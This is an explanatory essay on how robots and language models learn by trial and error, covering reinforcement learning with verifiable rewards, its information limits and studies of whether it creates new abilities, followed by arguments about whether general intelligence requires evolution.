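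A robot learning housework needs varied experience above all, and large collections of recordings are currently the most practical source of it. Practice then makes particular skills faster and more reliable. The evidence for housework is weaker because most tests involve a few short tasks rather than a day's unsupervised work in a stranger's home. Rewarding a robot automatically for housework is also hard. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can make all the right movements when washing a cup and still leave it dirty, so it needs a separate way to check that the cup is clean.

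Short practice times on single tasks are weak evidence of general ability. HIL-SERL's 12 tasks took 23.75 hours in total, or about two hours each. At that rate, 1,000 tasks would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year for the person supervising. That is far less than 50,000 hours of recordings, but it would produce 1,000 separate policies, each trained for a particular set-up. SERL's circuit-board policy, for example, always started within an area 10 centimetres square. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) adds that methods like HIL-SERL don't explicitly address changes in what the robot sees, which would be a problem in an unfamiliar kitchen.

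A general learner should also need less practice on its twelfth task than on its first. HIL-SERL's training times can't show this, because the robot learned each skill separately. *ACCRUE* (2026) poses a more suitable problem, in which a pretrained robot practises one task after another. The robot can collect new experience only on the current task, and has to use what it learned earlier to learn faster without losing its old skills.

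## What does trial and error add to a model trained on human text?

Most of the robots that learned precise tasks within an hour or two started with demonstrations. Language models start with far more demonstrations, because human text is full of worked solutions, arguments and computer programs. Developers then train the models by trial and error on tasks where software can check the result, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

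The language model is the policy, and each token it writes is an action. It makes several attempts at the same problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs the code against tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists valid proofs and simulator scores as results a program can check. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

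A common method called GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its group. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

A = (r − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 out of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, although it most needs to learn from the hardest problems.

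A model usually practises in an artificial setting, such as a set of exam questions with an answer key, a copy of some software on a sealed-off computer, or an imitation shopping website. This hardly matters for mathematics, because a correct proof is correct anywhere, just as a move in Go has the same effect on any board. But an imitation website, like a robot simulator, can differ from what it imitates in ways its builders missed.

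Practice on live systems would be more realistic, but it could harm people who have nothing to do with the training. For example, an agent learning to use a real airline's website by trial and error might reserve the last seats on a flight and then abandon the booking.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. If training shows it the right answer, it gains log₂(1/p) bits of information. If a checker only marks the model's own answer right or wrong, the average gain is at most

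H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p)).

| Chance of success, p | Seeing the right answer | Learning only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.00018 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | 0.011 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

A pass-or-fail result is most informative when the model succeeds half the time. When the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, seeing the answer gives nearly 900 times as much information as a pass-or-fail result does on average.

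Pretraining has to come first because a model with random weights would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would get a one-token answer right about once in 100,000 attempts, and a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, however unlikely it was to guess right, and so raises its success rate enough for trial and error to work.

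Dwarkesh Patel argues that the table makes RL look better than it is. If each tenfold increase in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation, as scaling laws suggest, a model that improves from 1 success in 100,000 attempts to 1 in 10 spends three-quarters of its training at success rates so low that each pass or fail gives less than a tenth of a bit of information. Self-play avoids this problem because an opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near one half. This helps explain how AlphaZero could learn without any human games.

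Longer attempts make the comparison even less favourable to reinforcement learning. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pretraining offers about 3 bits per token for most of its length. As a check, he divides the capacity of GPT-4's weights, roughly 30 trillion bits, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, which also gives 3. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one pass or fail, and an agent working on a long task may write a million. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens could supply about 30,000 bits, compared with at most one from a reasoning attempt of the same length.

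Ord stresses that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Developers can also give partial credit, which provides more information per attempt. He suspects the shortage of information affects breadth more than depth, so a model can become excellent at the tasks it practises while improving little at others.

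In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that RL works much better than this count predicts. A few hundred or a few thousand training steps can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance, and ten steps are sometimes enough for large gains. He also says that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well than RL, even though the count predicts the opposite because imitation supplies far more bits than a pass or fail.

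His explanation, which he calls speculative, is that most of the bits in imitation act as noise because they concern things that don't matter to the task, such as which of two equally good phrases comes next. The little information in a reward is all about success.

The two views are compatible, because the count limits how much practice can teach, and a strong model may need to learn very little. A training run with 1,000 steps, 128 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem includes about 2 million attempts, so the passes and fails contain at most about 2 million bits, or 256 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a model English or medicine, but it could be plenty to teach it when to check a calculation or abandon a method that isn't working. Millidge agrees that RL can't teach a language from scratch, and that it works only on models that are already close to being able to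 do the task.

### Finding solutions the model already had

A model that does better after practice may have learned something new, or it may now do reliably what it could already do occasionally. To tell the difference, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

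1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

The table shows an invented case with two problems, in which practice greatly improves one and ruins the other.

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| After practice | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this pattern in mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. With one attempt per problem, models trained by RL did better than the base models they started from. As the number of attempts rose to tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded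 that RL had made existing solutions more likely, but that the models had lost some rarer ones. Models trained on a stronger model's solutions, however, gained new solutions.

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that the researchers used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 rarely solved problems on a test of school mathematics, and for five of six on AIME. Luck is even less likely to explain success in programming, where the code has to pass every test.

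*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the same effect in a small mathematics model, using 29 problems that the model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved these problems in 23.5% of single random attempts, and with 64 attempts at each, it solved all 29 at least once.

Much of the improvement from RL can come from changing a small share of a model's tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model whose score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with RL. They had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin every answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

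RL seems to do more than make a model favour its own most likely answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues sampled from the base model in a way that made its likely choices even more likely, but this did not consistently improve its AIME scores. Only a few token choices were important, but the researchers could find them only by running the trained model at every token. Each substitution also changed everything the base model wrote afterwards, and the answers became almost twice as long.

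### When practice creates an ability

Making a model more reliable at small steps can have a large effect on long problems. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 20% of the time, it will get all ten right about once in 10 million attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that figure to 90%, it will solve the whole problem about 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument and concludes that RL can produce long chains of reasoning that the base model did not have. Someone could still call this sharpening, but the base model would not have achieved the same result in any realistic number of attempts.

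A model can be good at every step of a task and still fail at the whole task. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small language models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, so applying both in that order turns 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Qu tested the models on sequences of two to four operations that included both. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

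| Training before RL | One attempt: before and after RL | 64 attempts: before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Both, plus 100 examples of sequences | 6%, 45% | 18%, 48% |
| Both, plus 300 examples of sequences | 75%, 99% | 89%, 100% |

The model in the second row could do each operation perfectly but never combined them successfully, so it never earned a reward. With 100 examples, it sometimes succeeded, and RL then greatly increased the number of problems it could solve within 64 attempts. With 300 examples, it could solve most of the problems before RL, so RL mainly made it more reliable.

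A different model, Gemma, improved from 0% to 48% without any examples of sequences. Qu found in its training records that before RL, Gemma could solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few lucky successes were enough for RL to start improving the model. Qu argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the model can do beforehand, so the question has no general answer.

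Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion with models they pretrained themselves, which let them control everything the models had seen. They pretrained the models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. RL never increased the share of these problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts. But RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, increased that share for longer problems by up to 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were much too hard did not help in this way.

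They also tested whether RL could carry a skill into a new setting, for example from problems about zoos to problems about schools. It could when simple examples from the new setting made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when the setting made up 0.1% or was absent. An ordinary web corpus contains at least a little text on an enormous number of subjects, which may be one reason RL works so well on large language models.

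According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), the same condition applies when a model has to combine remembered facts with facts in its prompt. If the model had learned the two skills separately, RL gave it an advantage that persisted even over many attempts. If it had instead memorised examples of the combined task, the version without RL caught up within 32 attempts.

A few worked examples from another source can help a model make progress by trial and error on problems it rarely or never solves alone. Cai and colleagues identified problems that a model could not solve in 256 attempts, or solved only rarely. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to 20 of these, and the first model trained on them before practising by RL. The researchers did this three times, looking for newly difficult problems in each round. Across five models, the average share of test problems solved within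 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL reduced it by 0.5 points.

More attempts can sometimes replace a teacher. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps of RL with 16 attempts per problem. When they increased the number of attempts to 512, its mathematics scores started rising again. A solution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in each attempt will turn up in 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts, but in 40% of groups of 512.

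That gain takes more computation, since 512 attempts require 32 times as much as 16. Liu and colleagues give a second reason for using large groups. An update makes the correct answers that the model sampled more likely, sometimes at the expense of correct answers that it missed, and larger groups miss fewer. This effect could explain why some of Yue and colleagues' models lost solutions. If so, the loss comes from particular training methods rather than from trial and error itself. The results show that the plateau wasn't a fixed limit, though a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model has gained new solutions.

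*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the length of training matters too. Early on, RL concentrates on solutions that already work, which can narrow a model's abilities. If training continues long enough, RL can begin to favour less likely solutions and widen them again.

### Transfer and forgetting

The main alternative to RL at this stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used each method to train models on a card game and a navigation task, then tested them with the rules or appearance of the task changed. For example, a model might practise with jacks worth 10 and then play with jacks worth 11. Models trained by RL coped with the changes, while those trained by imitation tended to stick to the rules they had learned. The models still needed some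 imitation training before RL so that they would produce answers in a consistent format.

The later paper *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) supports part of this result. Its models learned to carry out chains of three operations. RL improved their performance only slightly on combinations they had already seen, but much more on new ones. On chains of four, a model trained only by imitation scored 4.8%. After 300 steps of RL on chains of three, it scored 42.6%, compared with 14.8% after the same amount of RL on single operations. Like Qu's experiment, this suggests that models need practice at combining steps as well as at the individual steps.

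RL's advantage over imitation also depends on the quality of the examples being imitated. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models sometimes reason better after imitating a stronger model than after RL, and proposes filtering the examples so that imitation generalises as well as RL.

Practice may also erase less of what a model already knows than copying human solutions does. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) make this claim in the subtitle of *RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less*. A simple calculation shows why it is plausible. The smallest change that would make a model always succeed is to keep its successful answers in their existing proportions and remove the rest. If it already succeeds a quarter of the time, each successful answer becomes four times as likely, which is a change of log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the model instead has to copy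 a human solution to which it gives a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰, the change is 300 bits, even if the model had a good solution of its own. A larger change is more likely to disturb other skills.

In practice, RL changes a model more than necessary. Before training, Zhang, Lu and colleagues' model began its answers in an average of 15.6 different ways across 16 attempts at a problem, but afterwards the average was 3.2. A model can keep its knowledge of other subjects and still lose much of the variety in its answers, which matters when a hard problem needs an unusual approach.

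### Learning more from each attempt

A pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what happens in an attempt. By the time a programming agent fails, it has usually seen error messages, learned where files are and ruled out some explanations. It can use all of this in its next attempt, but only while the record of the failed one stays in its context.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Experience Distillation, a method for making the benefit permanent. An agent first attempts the same task several times, with its earlier attempts in context. A "teacher", which is the same model given a summary of all the attempts, then goes back to each recorded moment and decides what to do next. The researchers then train the model to make the same decisions without the summary. The agent doesn't carry out the teacher's decisions, so this stage needs no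 further interaction with the environment.

They tested the method on 749 programming tasks and six text adventure games, in which the player types commands and reads what happens.

| Method | Programming tasks solved | Average game score |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| Earlier attempts kept in context | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Imitating the recorded attempts | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Experience Distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |
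| Reinforcement learning | 17.7% | 29.9 |

On the programming tasks, Experience Distillation kept 64.8% of the improvement from having the records in context, and on the games it kept 93.4%. RL did worse despite using 9.6 times as many attempts on the programming tasks and 57.2 times as many on the games.

These results complicate Millidge's explanation. Imitating the recorded attempts did badly, as he would expect, but Experience Distillation did better than RL even though it also trains the model token by token. Token-by-token training can evidently work very well if the tokens come from decisions made with hindsight.

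The scores in the table are for tasks that the agent had already practised. On 494 programming tasks that were new to it, Experience Distillation raised the success rate only from 4.6% to 8.8%. A person who had worked through 749 programming problems would probably have gained more general skill. The method also replaces interaction with computation. For the best result, the teacher model generated nearly three times as much text as the 61.7 million tokens of recorded experience. This is worthwhile if each attempt requires a slow experiment or an expert's time, but not if attempts take little time or effort.

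Another way to reduce real interaction is to use a synthetic environment, in which a language model writes the website's or game's response to each of the agent's actions. This is similar to practising in a learned world model. Gou and colleagues tried using a synthetic environment to produce longer examples for the student to learn from. In the game *Detective*, the student kept 19% of the benefit of experience when the examples were simulated playthroughs of up to 100 decisions, 68% when they included only one simulated response, and 87% when they included none.

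Errors seem to build up in simulated text much as they do in simulated physics, but in another of the five games the single simulated response helped. The experiment used simulation only to generate examples for imitation. An agent that practised with RL in a synthetic environment and regularly returned to the real one might do better.

### Where there is no human record

These methods all depend on people's earlier work, which supplied the pretraining text and usually the problems, answers and tests. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and moved beyond what people have written about.

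One difficulty is that a new technique has no literature. Today's models can use the transformer because they learned from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that cover it. They would have learned much less from the original paper alone. An AI system that invented a replacement might be worse at using it than at using the transformer. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". People face a version of this problem too, and physicists now understand general relativity better than Einstein did in 1917. But people need fewer examples, so the effect is smaller for them.

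An AI system could write the missing literature itself by applying the technique to a wide range of problems and recording the results. This would take a lot of computation, and Forethought notes that models often learn less well from text written by other models than from human text.

A second difficulty is that developers currently improve their data by drawing on people who are better than the model. They pay experts to record how they work, or ask a model to rebuild software that people have already written and tested. Once a model is better than the experts, it has nobody to copy. Practice can still produce better data then, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it.

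Forethought expects both difficulties to slow AI research without stopping it, and would be surprised if they made a period of rapid, AI-driven improvement take more than twice as long. This forecast is based on argument, and no experiment has tested it. It is most convincing for work that a computer can check easily, such as whether a new training method reduces a model's error.

Even then, some attempts have to succeed before RL can reinforce them. Qu's models needed a few examples of sequences or some lucky successes, and Cai and colleagues' models needed a teacher. If nobody has solved a problem before, the learner has to find the first solution itself by working up through easier problems, reasoning its way closer, or making a very large number of attempts.

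The time needed for many attempts depends on how long each one takes to check. If an attempt has a one in a million chance of success, a learner needs about 3 million attempts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. At one second each, a single computer could finish them in 35 days. If each attempt meant spending a week making and testing a new battery material, one laboratory would need about 57,000 years.

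## Could general intelligence arise without evolution's trial and error?

Evolution is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence without a teacher or an earlier record to copy. The claim that its trial and error was necessary could mean three things. The strongest version is that general intelligence requires an evolutionary process, in which a population varies and selection keeps what works. A weaker version is that a general learner needs the information accumulated through evolution, but could get it from any source. The weakest is that someone or something has to learn by trial and error, whether that is an animal's ancestors, the people who wrote a training text, the engineers or the machine itself.

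No particular history is logically necessary for intelligence, because a program works the same way whatever produced it. If a robot became generally intelligent after 20 years of practice and engineers copied its software into a second robot, the second would have the same abilities as soon as they switched it on, without having practised anything. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton predicts that people will copy trained robots in this way instead of making each one learn from scratch. The practical difficulty is finding a generally intelligent program in the first place.

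### One route among others

People cite evolution as a reason for optimism about AI at least as often as they cite it as an obstacle. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the optimistic argument, which holds that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, so people can probably produce it too. The argument doesn't imply that engineers must imitate evolution. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from them, but building an aeroplane didn't require repeating the evolution of flight.

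The argument also has a gap, because our existence may give us no evidence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence might evolve on most planets that have life, or it might take so much luck that it evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Either way, everyone who wonders about this lives on a planet where it evolved.

Philosophers disagree about whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Every member of that group finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, so finding this is not evidence that it is common. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours theories on which more observers like you exist. There would be vastly more of them if intelligence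 evolved easily, so on this view your existence is very strong evidence that it does.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a fair coin. Heads creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10, and tails creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, heads is 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. With self-indication added, the two are equally likely, because self-indication favors tails 100 to 1 for creating 100 times as many people, which cancels the advantage of heads.

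The self-indication assumption almost settles the question without any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will find this objectionable, so they look for evidence that also works under the self-sampling assumption alone.

Some evidence about how much luck evolution needed comes from abilities that evolved more than once. Selection effects guarantee that we find intelligence among our own ancestors, but they don't guarantee that we find it in other branches of life. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. So once nervous systems existed, evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to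 produce fairly clever animals. It may still have needed luck to produce the first nervous systems, or to get from a crow's abilities to a person's.

Timing provides more evidence. Call a step in evolution "hard" if it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that succeed at all, the share that succeed in the first fraction x of the available time is therefore

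xⁿ.

If Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years and people appeared with 1.1 billion left, they appeared 80% of the way through that period. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21% of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so at least this early. With 100 hard steps, only about one in 5 billion would. A handful of hard steps is therefore plausible, but hundreds are not. The model also makes it very unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

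The model can't detect every kind of luck. On most planets, for example, the first nervous system to evolve might quickly fill every niche and then be impossible to build on. But the model does make it hard to maintain the most pessimistic view, that intelligence required a long series of extremely unlikely events. None of this evidence suggests that evolution is the only process that could find a design for intelligence.

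### The cost of running evolution again

Engineers who found no other method could in principle repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, they have 10²⁴ between them. Other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second. To fit a billion years of evolution into a single year, the simulation would have to run a billion times faster than life, which requires

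10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second,

or about 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations over the year. Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the neurons are, though the cheapest model they mention would give a lower end of 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶.

Ajeya Cotra made a similar calculation in 2020 for *Biological Anchors*, a well-known forecast of AI progress. One of several biological quantities the forecast compared with AI training was the "evolution anchor", which Epoch AI defines as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was as simple as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at once. Together they would have performed about 10²⁵ operations per second for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, a total of about 10⁴¹ operations.

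Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. According to the 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, the computation used to train leading models has since grown about 3.6-fold per year. At that rate, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in the early 2050s, if the growth could continue that long.

Critics have proposed very different totals. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists an adjustment of up to a million-fold for selection effects, because evolution might have to run on many planets to succeed on one. Cotra's figure covers only brains, and simulating the environment as well could raise the total to 10⁴⁵ operations by one estimate, or 10⁶⁰ if the simulation included every molecule on Earth.

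The computation needed could also be far lower, because evolution didn't select specifically for intelligence. Much of its selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could select directly for reasoning in a simple artificial world. Shulman and Bostrom say this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cutting 3 × 10⁴⁴ operations by 25 orders of magnitude would leave less computation than GPT-3 used, while cutting it by five would leave about 10¹⁶ times as much as GPT-3 used. This range is too wide to show whether repeating evolution is practical.

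Repeating evolution in the physical world would be impractical. Shulman and Bostrom note that physical robots would have to run in real time, so recreating important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

The history of Cotra's forecast also suggests that engineers don't need to match evolution's effort. Her central estimate for human-level AI was in the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* attributes most of the error to algorithms, which have reduced the need for computation much faster than she assumed. She expected improved methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%.

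### Why every learner needs a prior

Even if engineers can avoid evolution's process, they still have to give a learner a starting point that favors some conclusions over others. Suppose that mushrooms differ in ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red. That makes 1,024 kinds, and since each could be poisonous or safe, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for which kinds are poisonous. A learner that knows the answer for 1,023 kinds has eliminated all but two of the rules. Those two disagree about the last kind, so a learner that began with no preference among the rules can only guess.

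Any learner that generalises must favour some possibilities over others before it sees the evidence. For example, a learner that expects simple rules might infer from a few dozen examples that red mushrooms are poisonous. The "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning show that all learners do equally well when averaged over every possible rule. A learner that starts with no preferences among rules therefore can't become intelligent, however much experience it gets.

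But a prior doesn't have to contain facts about any particular world. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described one that only favours simplicity. It treats every possible computer program as a theory of what will happen next, and gives a program of L bits an initial weight of

2⁻ᴸ,

so each additional bit halves the weight. The learner predicts by a weighted vote and discards every program that turns out to be wrong.

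This learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. Suppose that each prediction is a yes or a no, and that the shortest program for the true rule has K bits. The weights can be set up so that they add up to no more than 1. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining weight was behind the wrong answer, and the learner discards it. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ is left. The true program is never wrong, so its weight of 2⁻ᴷ is always part of what is left. Therefore

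2⁻ᴷ ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, which means m ≤ K.

A learner facing a rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down will make at most 1,000 mistakes, even if it runs forever. Solomonoff proved a similar result for worlds that involve chance. If the rule that gives the true probabilities takes K bits to write down, the expected squared errors in the learner's probabilities add up to at most (ln 2)/2 × K, or about 0.35K.

Inherited knowledge helps this learner by making the true rule shorter to describe, but each inherited bit lowers the limit on its mistakes by only one. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, and a human eye sends the brain that much data in about ten minutes. Much of the eye's data is repetitive, and the theorem doesn't limit how long the informative parts take to arrive. Still, an ideal learner could replace the amount of information in the genome without much difficulty.

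Searching through all possible programs would take too much computation. There are about 10³⁰ programs with 100 bits, so a computer that tested a billion billion of them per second would need 40,000 years. Even unlimited speed would not be enough, since no general method can tell which programs will run forever without giving an answer. On this view, evolution gave animals a way to learn with a practical amount of computation, and that method is harder to replace than the genome's 0.75 gigabytes of data.

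The theorem also applies only to a learner that observes without acting. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of prior can ruin a learner of this kind if it also chooses actions. If it starts out convinced that trying anything new will bring permanent disaster, it never tries, so it never discovers that it was wrong.

### Selection, design or records

Real learners need a prior that suits their world and is practical to compute with. Selection can supply one, and the computer scientist Jeff Clune thinks engineers should take advantage of this. In *AI-GAs* (2019), he proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would search automatically for network architectures, learning rules, and training environments. His main reason is that learned methods have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, as with the visual features used in image recognition.

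POET, a system Clune and colleagues introduced the same year, shows why searching for environments could matter. It created obstacle courses for simulated walkers, trained a walker on each, and sometimes moved walkers from one course to another. Some walkers mastered courses that the researchers could not solve by training on those courses directly. Clune argues that this approach may be the fastest route to general AI, but not that it is the only one.

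Steven Byrnes expects people to do most of the design work that evolution did for humans, and the AI to learn the rest in training. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compares the genome to the code that engineers write for a learning system, and a person's lifetime to the training run.

Byrnes argues that automatic search is best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated for people to write. An image classifier is a good example, because it needs to know countless details about what trucks and faces look like, and a computer can test it thousands of times per second. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take a supercomputer weeks to run but may rely on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again. People can work out such principles, and Byrnes points out that people invented every well-known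 learning algorithm.

In 2025, a computer search by Oh, Silver and colleagues discovered a learning rule that outperformed the human-designed rules for Atari games, which weakens that last point. But the search filled in one part of a system that people had otherwise designed, and Byrnes accepts that kind of search. The result suggests that the two approaches can be combined, with people choosing the framework and a search improving parts of it.

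Byrnes also offers a reason why intelligence took evolution so long that wouldn't apply to engineers. Much of what people can do depends on culture, and early humans gained little from culture when there was nobody to share ideas with or learn from. Engineers can avoid this problem by giving a machine a library to learn from at the start.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks training on records can do some of what evolution did. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called pretraining a "crappy" form of evolution, meaning a crude but practical way to reach a starting point for further learning. He says it gives a model both knowledge and a "cognitive core", his term for a set of general methods for learning and solving problems. He suspects that models rely too much on the knowledge, and would like to remove much of it while keeping the core.

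The comparison between pretraining and evolution is loose. Pretraining sets every weight in a network directly, whereas a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a human brain. Pretraining also gives a model some of what people learn from culture and schooling, as well as some of what they inherit. Karpathy himself says AI companies are building something more like ghosts than animals, because their models begin by imitating what people have written.

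In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose combining all these sources in a machine with one system that learns by observing and another that learns by acting, as children do. Between about six and twelve months, babies get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages, just by listening. But they don't learn to walk by watching adults. They roll and crawl first, and find their balance by trial and error.

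A third system would decide when to watch, when to act, and which data to learn from. Engineers now make those decisions before a model is released, and Dupoux and colleagues write that models learn "essentially *nothing*" afterwards. They propose building the new machine with an outer loop inspired by evolution, which would set the starting state of the two learning systems and train the third system along with them. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't show that the complete design works.

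### Do language models show that evolution was unnecessary?

Language models did not evolve, but they can write programs and prove theorems. In the simple games of ARC-AGI-3, the best recent models work out unfamiliar rules in about as many actions as a first-time human player. These abilities are strong evidence that much general competence doesn't require a new evolutionary process. Developers do try many designs and keep the best, which is a kind of selection, but they have tried far fewer than evolution did, and they choose each one with some idea of why it should work.

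It's less clear whether language models could work without the information that evolution gathered. They did not inherit a genome, but they learned from text written by people who did. Those people assume that objects persist, that others have intentions, and that pain is bad, and a model can learn these assumptions from their writing without having needed them to survive.

Some of the information evolution gathered is also available from other sources, because much of it is about the world and can still be learned from it. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, image networks with no evolved knowledge learned to recognise an object from new angles using only what a newborn chick would see. Training on patterns from a computer-generated grid helped Lee and colleagues' models with later learning. These results suggest that a learner can acquire at least some useful priors from other data. However,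 each result covers only a small part of what a brain inherits, and people designed the networks.

Other information is hard to get from text. Sutton points out that nobody can teach a child to pronounce "Paris" by listing the right muscle movements, and Javed adds that one person's movements would produce a different sound in another person's mouth. Each speaker has to find their own movements. Sutton considers fluent language only about a quarter of intelligence. That fraction is a guess, but a model's success with text is weaker evidence about skills such as moving and balancing, which animals had long before anyone could write.

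Language models are not evidence that a machine could become intelligent without anyone's trial and error. The people who wrote the training text learned by trying things, and so did the engineers who built the models. Dupoux and colleagues note that experts arrived at today's training recipes largely by trial and error, and Byrnes includes trial and error in his description of ordinary engineering. The table compares language models with three other cases.

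| Case | New run of evolution | Information evolution gathered | Somebody's trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of a human brain | No | Yes, copied | Yes, by the person and their ancestors |
| Language model | No | Some, through text and design | Yes, by people and then by the model |
| AlphaZero, within board games | No | Only through its designers | Yes, in simulation |
| Solomonoff's ideal predictor | No | None | None |

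Only the ideal predictor avoids trial and error altogether, and nobody can build it. A lucky guess could also produce an intelligent program, but the chance would be negligible for anything complicated.

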